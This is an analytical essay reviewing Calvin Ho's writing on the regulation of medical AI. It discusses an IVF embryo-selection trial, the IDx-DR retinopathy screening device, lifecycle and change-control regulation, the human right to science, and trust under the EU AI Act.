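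Ho relies on a randomised trial that Peter Illingworth and colleagues published in 2024. All the embryos grew in incubators that took time-lapse images. On the fifth day, the researchers randomly assigned patients to have an embryo chosen by the usual method or by a deep-learning algorithm. The clinical pregnancy rate was 48.2% with the usual method and 46.5% with AI. The trial was designed to show that AI was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the usual method by more than a set margin, but it did not show this. The result gives patients no reason to expect a better chance of pregnancy with AI, though it does not prove that AI is worse.

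The algorithm saved laboratory time, but the equipment cost so much more than conventional incubators that the net cost was higher. Ho concludes that patients would pay much more for "almost no improvement in outcome", though the pregnancy rate with AI was actually slightly lower.

Hong Kong licenses fertility clinics under its Human Reproductive Technology Ordinance, and the accompanying code of practice emphasises informed consent. Ho objects that consent cannot make up for missing evidence. A clinic can tell a patient everything known about an AI add-on and still be unable to say whether it works. Apart from general rules on clinical trials, he finds nothing in Hong Kong's system that supports producing reliable evidence. The voluntary device listing does not fill this gap, because a company can avoid its requirements by not applying.

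Ho compares AI with an earlier technology, a prenatal blood test that screens for Down syndrome. Research with obstetric providers in Hong Kong found that they relied on general pamphlets, had little time for counselling and saw less need for consent procedures than with invasive tests. In mainland China, regulators suspended all prenatal genetic testing in 2014 because the quality of tests varied and companies made unsupported claims. They later gave conditional permits to a few tests. Ho credits this regulated market with making better evidence possible, and cites a later study of 189,809 cases. The comparison supports regulating AI early, before excessive claims provoke a ban.

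Ho's remedy is a "regulatory environment" with five features. It would let people participate in the existing systems for data and devices, and support collaboration between people with different roles, so that human oversight of AI is meaningful. Ethics governance would protect the people involved. Trust would depend on the whole system rather than on each transaction between patient and clinic, and regulators would combine ideas from ethics, law and human rights. He also wants continued monitoring and randomised trials, while keeping research distinct from treatment.

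Ho explains the problem more convincingly than he explains how to solve it. He shows that a patient's consent is a poor substitute for a trial, but he does not say which authority should require a trial, who should pay for it, or whether clinics may charge for AI before the results are known. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to weigh pregnancy rates against safety or laboratory efficiency, and who should decide. A compulsory device law could settle some of these questions by requiring clinical evidence before a device can be sold.

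### Is there an Asian approach?

The differences within the Greater Bay Area are a strong reason not to speak of one Asian approach, and including other countries makes the differences larger. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (2026) describes Japan's approach as mostly "soft law", which relies more on guidelines and organisations' own procedures than on binding rules. Taiwan has had guidance on classifying medical software since 2022, but *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (2026) finds that its regulator has not yet formally addressed AI agents that help run clinical trials. India and Singapore both have device regulators, but *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (2026) lists India's data protection board as only proposed, while Singapore has a data protection commission and a specialised health-technology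 agency.

Shared values do not make the approach distinctively Asian either. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's report found broad agreement that rules should adapt as technology changes, cover a product's whole life and fit with device regulation. But the speakers discussed Europe, North America and the Middle East as well as China.

Ho's reasoning is consistent across cases. In the insurance article he questions whether control over personal data is enough to sustain trust, and in the IVF chapter he argues that informed consent is not enough. In both he wants institutions that check the technology on people's behalf and give them a part in governing it. He applies this argument to Asian cases but draws on international sources. The insurance article uses EU data protection law, and the IVF chapter uses a UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights that applies in Hong Kong.

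## Ho on turning principles into regulation

Ho's clearest published link to the 2021 guidance is a three-page commentary he wrote with Malpani, the guidance's lead writer. *Scaling up the Research Ethics Framework for Healthcare Machine Learning* (Ho and Malpani, 2022) cites the guidance and appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. It responds to *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (2022) by McCradden, Anderson and colleagues at a children's hospital in Toronto.

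The Toronto framework divides research on medical AI into three stages. In the first, researchers explore existing patient data for patterns worth testing. In the second, the "silent period", they run the model on current patients but keep its output from the people treating them, so an error can't affect care. In the third stage, clinicians use the model in a prospective study. Each stage has its own ethical justification, and researchers can apply the stages separately.

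Ho and Malpani argue for stronger global governance that would serve low- and middle-income countries, support systematic research on medical AI and help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A hospital's ethics committee can require a silent period for its own patients, but it has no authority over a clinic abroad that buys the finished product.

In the same month, Ho's *Operationalizing “One Health” as “One Digital Health” Through a Global Framework* (2022) proposed new rules for sharing health data and the resulting benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, already provides for sharing benefits with those who supply plant, animal or microbial material. Ho would extend this to human material and genetic sequence data. He argues that countries will not share pathogens or data without fair access to the resulting vaccines, and that fear of stigma and exploitation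 keeps individuals from sharing.

### The eye-screening device IDx-DR

In *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, Ho (2023) discusses devices that could keep learning after approval. His main example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a notice from the American College of Physicians, lists the device's two possible results as referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

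The evidence came from a trial at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results.

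The main analysis covered 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its adjusted specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the target. IDx, which makes the software, funded the trial.

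According to Ho, the FDA accepted the remaining errors because it reasoned that later screening could catch a missed case, since the disease progresses slowly, and that an eye specialist would examine anyone with a false alarm.

The software had learned to recognise signs of retinopathy from more than a million image patches. Before the trial, a contractor locked it and denied the company access until the data were final. If the software had changed midway, the results would have described a mixture of versions. Ho explains that locking also kept the range of outputs manageable, so the FDA could assess IDx-DR much like a device without AI.

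Ho is less accurate about the trial itself. He writes that it tested the system until it was "autodidactic", or self-taught, but Abràmoff and colleagues describe software that had finished learning before the first patient enrolled. The FDA may have caused some confusion by defining this type of device, in its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, as software with "an adaptive algorithm". IDx-DR therefore shows how a regulator avoided the problem of a device that learns in use. That is still useful for Ho's argument, but it offers no experience of regulating such a device.

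### Why a fixed risk class is not enough

Regulators in the United States, the EU and China sort medical devices by risk. The FDA put IDx-DR in Class II, for moderate risk, through a procedure for devices with no approved equivalent. Makers of similar products could then reach the market by showing that theirs were substantially equivalent, usually without new clinical evidence. A weakness in the first product can therefore affect later ones. Ho cites research on devices approved by comparison with a product that had already had the most serious type of recall. These were six times more likely to be recalled themselves than similar devices.

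The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, uses a separate table for software as a medical device. It categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's output is to decisions about care. Category IV is for software with the greatest potential effect on patients.

| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
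|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses the patient | IV | III | II |
| Drives decisions about care | III | II | I |
| Only informs those decisions | II | I | I |

Ho does not place IDx-DR in the table, but it fits best in category III. Retinopathy can cause blindness but usually develops slowly, so the condition is serious rather than critical, and the software makes the diagnosis. If a regulator saw the device only as a way to decide on referrals, its output would "drive" care and the category would fall to II. The category therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's description, which the IMDRF relies on for both the condition and the use of the output.

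The table leaves out how the software works. A locked IDx-DR and an adaptive one that learned from each clinic's patients would have the same purpose, and so the same category. Yet the 2018 trial would be good evidence only for the locked version. The adaptive one might improve, or it might deteriorate at a clinic where the patients or cameras differed from those in the trial, and its category would not reflect that risk.

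Ho objects to "point-in-time" regulation, which concentrates scrutiny before approval on the assumption that little will change afterwards. He accepts that this can work for ordinary devices and for AI with a fixed risk profile, but for adaptive devices he favours lifecycle regulation, in which oversight continues through use and updates.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan is one way to do this. The manufacturer submits the two-part plan with its application for approval. The first part lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second, the algorithm change protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change while controlling the risk to patients. The manufacturer then monitors the device in use and reports its performance to the FDA.

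A plan for an eye-screening device might allow the company to retrain the software on images from a new camera. The protocol could require the new version to reach 85% sensitivity on a test set not used in training, and require the company to restore the old version if performance fell in clinics. Adding glaucoma detection, however, would require fresh evidence because it would give the device a new medical purpose.

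IDx-DR went through a conventional review when its maker applied to the FDA again. The 510(k) Database entry *K203629 IDx-DR* shows that the agency cleared the submission in June 2021, after 181 days, without authorising a change control plan.

Ho's October 2023 article describes these plans as a proposal, but Congress had already written them into US device law in December 2022. Manufacturers no longer need a new application for a change that follows an approved plan. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on using the plans for AI, and it expects the changes to stay within the device's intended use.

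These plans suit planned updates better than unrestricted learning, because a company can specify in advance how it will test a new version but cannot list everything the software might learn from future patients. Ho also cites Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues, who warn that lighter review of updates can make it harder to know how devices perform after approval. He thinks unique device identifiers can help somewhat. These codes let regulators track a high-risk device from manufacture to disposal.

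### What the human right to science adds

Ho thinks lifecycle regulation is still left too much to regulators and manufacturers. He argues that patients and health workers should have a part in it, based on the human right to science, which is the right to take part in scientific progress and enjoy its benefits. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights include this right.

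He draws three elements from the scholarship on this right: everyone may benefit from science and contribute to it, scientists may pursue research, and states must provide laws and policies that make both possible. In his view, a rule that devices must always behave exactly as they did at approval would fail on all three. Patients would lose the benefits of improved performance, researchers could not develop the technology outside controlled trials, and the state would fail to provide a suitable environment.

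This is a good argument against freezing a device forever, but a weaker one for letting it learn continuously. A manufacturer can collect new data, train another version, test it and release it as a locked update. Patients would get much of the benefit, and regulators would know which version was in use. The right to science also supports caution because, as Ho notes, it requires states to ensure that treatments are evidence-based and their risks properly evaluated.

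The United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind the regulator that Ho discusses most. His argument has more legal force in China and the EU's member states, which have ratified the covenant.

Ho proposes putting the right into practice through "regulatory networks", which would link regulators, companies, patients, health workers and others without placing any group above the rest. The IMDRF already resembles such a network, but Ho wants wider public participation, partly because companies such as Google DeepMind and SenseTime have had so much influence over what gets built. Patients might take part as early as the design stage. The networks would supplement risk classes rather than replace them.

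Members of a network would draw on a "common fund of knowledges", a phrase Ho takes from research by Mariana Valverde and others on US laws about notifying communities of sex offenders. Courts there relied on a scale for predicting reoffending, which combined scientific, legal and social knowledge without turning all of it into law. Similarly, a network for medical AI could combine what engineers know about an algorithm with what nurses know about its use and what patients know about its effects. Ho hopes this would help regulators anticipate problems.

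Courts in those cases treated the scale as an objective measure, which made a contestable judgement about a person look like a scientific finding. A regulatory network could make a company's forecast of risk look just as scientific. Ho recognises that interest groups can dominate decisions about which risks matter, but he does not explain how a network would settle a disagreement, such as one between a patient group that wants early access and doctors who want another trial. A network without a hierarchy may have nobody with the authority to refuse an application, as the FDA can.

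### Diagnosis without a clinician

The main text of Ho's article does not discuss the 2021 guidance, but the two have much in common, including a human-rights basis and an emphasis on monitoring after launch. However, IDx-DR raises a difficulty for WHO's call for humans to stay in control of medical decisions.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means no doctor reviews the images at the point of care. The device determines who needs a referral, and specialists remain responsible for the final diagnosis. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an unusual arrangement that addresses part of WHO's concern about accountability.

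Human control is stronger after a positive result than after a negative one. An eye specialist examines patients who test positive, but nobody has to review the images of those who test negative. In the trial, the device missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, although it detected all 16 with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form. The family doctor can still refer a patient after a negative result, but many doctors do not feel able to judge a retina themselves.

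IDx-DR is still reasonably consistent with WHO's position, because screening for a single disease could fall under the Expert Group's exception for well-defined decisions that AI makes better than humans. Earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists detected only 33% to 73% of cases when measured against the same standard, though the trial did not compare the device directly with doctors or measure whether it saved anyone's sight. An adaptive version would be much harder to justify, because the software would have changed since the evidence for handing it the decision was gathered.

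Removing the clinician also makes safe learning harder. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous eye-screening systems gain speed and reach but lose continual feedback. If nobody checks the negative results, an adaptive device has no reliable way to learn which of them were wrong.

In poorer places, the choice may be between AI and no examination. Some legal scholars argued in 2024 that "human in the loop" rules, under which a qualified person can check and override each decision, are impractical where AI is used because specialists are unavailable. For example, health workers in rural Nigeria have used an app to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around birth, without a medical expert present. The scholars, who also cite the human right to science, would move the duty of oversight from the doctor to the state, which would certify a product before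 anyone used it.

Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, reach a similar position by starting from a different right. They conclude that if AI improves care and can be balanced against states' other obligations, states should not restrict it unnecessarily and may even have to invest in it.

The case against requiring a specialist for every scan is strong where there are no specialists. But certification cannot catch individual mistakes, and a country short of eye doctors may also lack people who can assess software. A workable compromise would be to have specialists elsewhere review a sample of the images, including negative ones.

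### Trust and the EU AI Act

Ho returned to participation in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024), an article on the EU's general law on AI. It starts from the fact that patients cannot investigate every system they depend on, so they rely on "proxies of trustworthiness", visible signs that others have done the checking. One such sign is the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The Act also requires risk management, technical documentation and human oversight for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices and tools for pricing health insurance.

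Ho and Caals think these signs are inadequate for AI that is still experimental. The Act provides two settings for such work. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the regulator. It stays liable for any harm to others, but the regulator may not fine it under the Act if it follows the plan in good faith. For some public-interest projects, including disease detection, the company may reuse personal data collected for another purpose. It must keep the data isolated, must not use them for decisions about the people concerned, and must delete them afterwards.

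The other setting is real-world testing outside a sandbox. Ho and Caals give the health care examples of systems that determine access to public health services or price health insurance. Companies need a testing plan and must report serious incidents. Participants give informed consent and can withdraw without penalty, much as they would in medical research.

Ho and Caals call trust in these settings "participatory" because those involved negotiate what they may expect of each other and revise the terms as they learn. This describes the relationship between a company and its regulator well, but it is less convincing for patients. Authorities may involve civil society groups in a sandbox where appropriate, but the plan is an agreement between the company and the authority. Patients asked to consent to a real-world test can accept or refuse its terms but have little power to negotiate them.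 The Act therefore falls short of the wider participation that Ho called for in 2023.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to the Act's idea of trustworthiness. They argue that it treats a system as trustworthy once experts, often the developer's own, judge its risks acceptable. People may have good reason to distrust a system that passes this test, particularly if they belong to a group that has suffered discrimination. Laux and colleagues think trustworthiness has to be maintained over time through controls, communication and accountability, both for the system and for the institution using it. They were writing about the Commission's original proposal, and only about AI in public institutions, though these include many European hospitals.

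Ho and Caals reply that the Act does not equate the two ideas. In their reading, it uses acceptable risk to bring AI systems into line with regulation, within a larger system of oversight. The Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, which answers part of the objection. But their reply does not settle who should decide which risks are acceptable. Many developers may still assess their own high-risk systems, and the people exposed to the risks have no comparable role.

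Ho and Caals wrote before the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so they could not draw on results from its sandboxes. The Act as passed required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2026, and its high-risk rules were to cover AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for medical devices until as late as August 2028.
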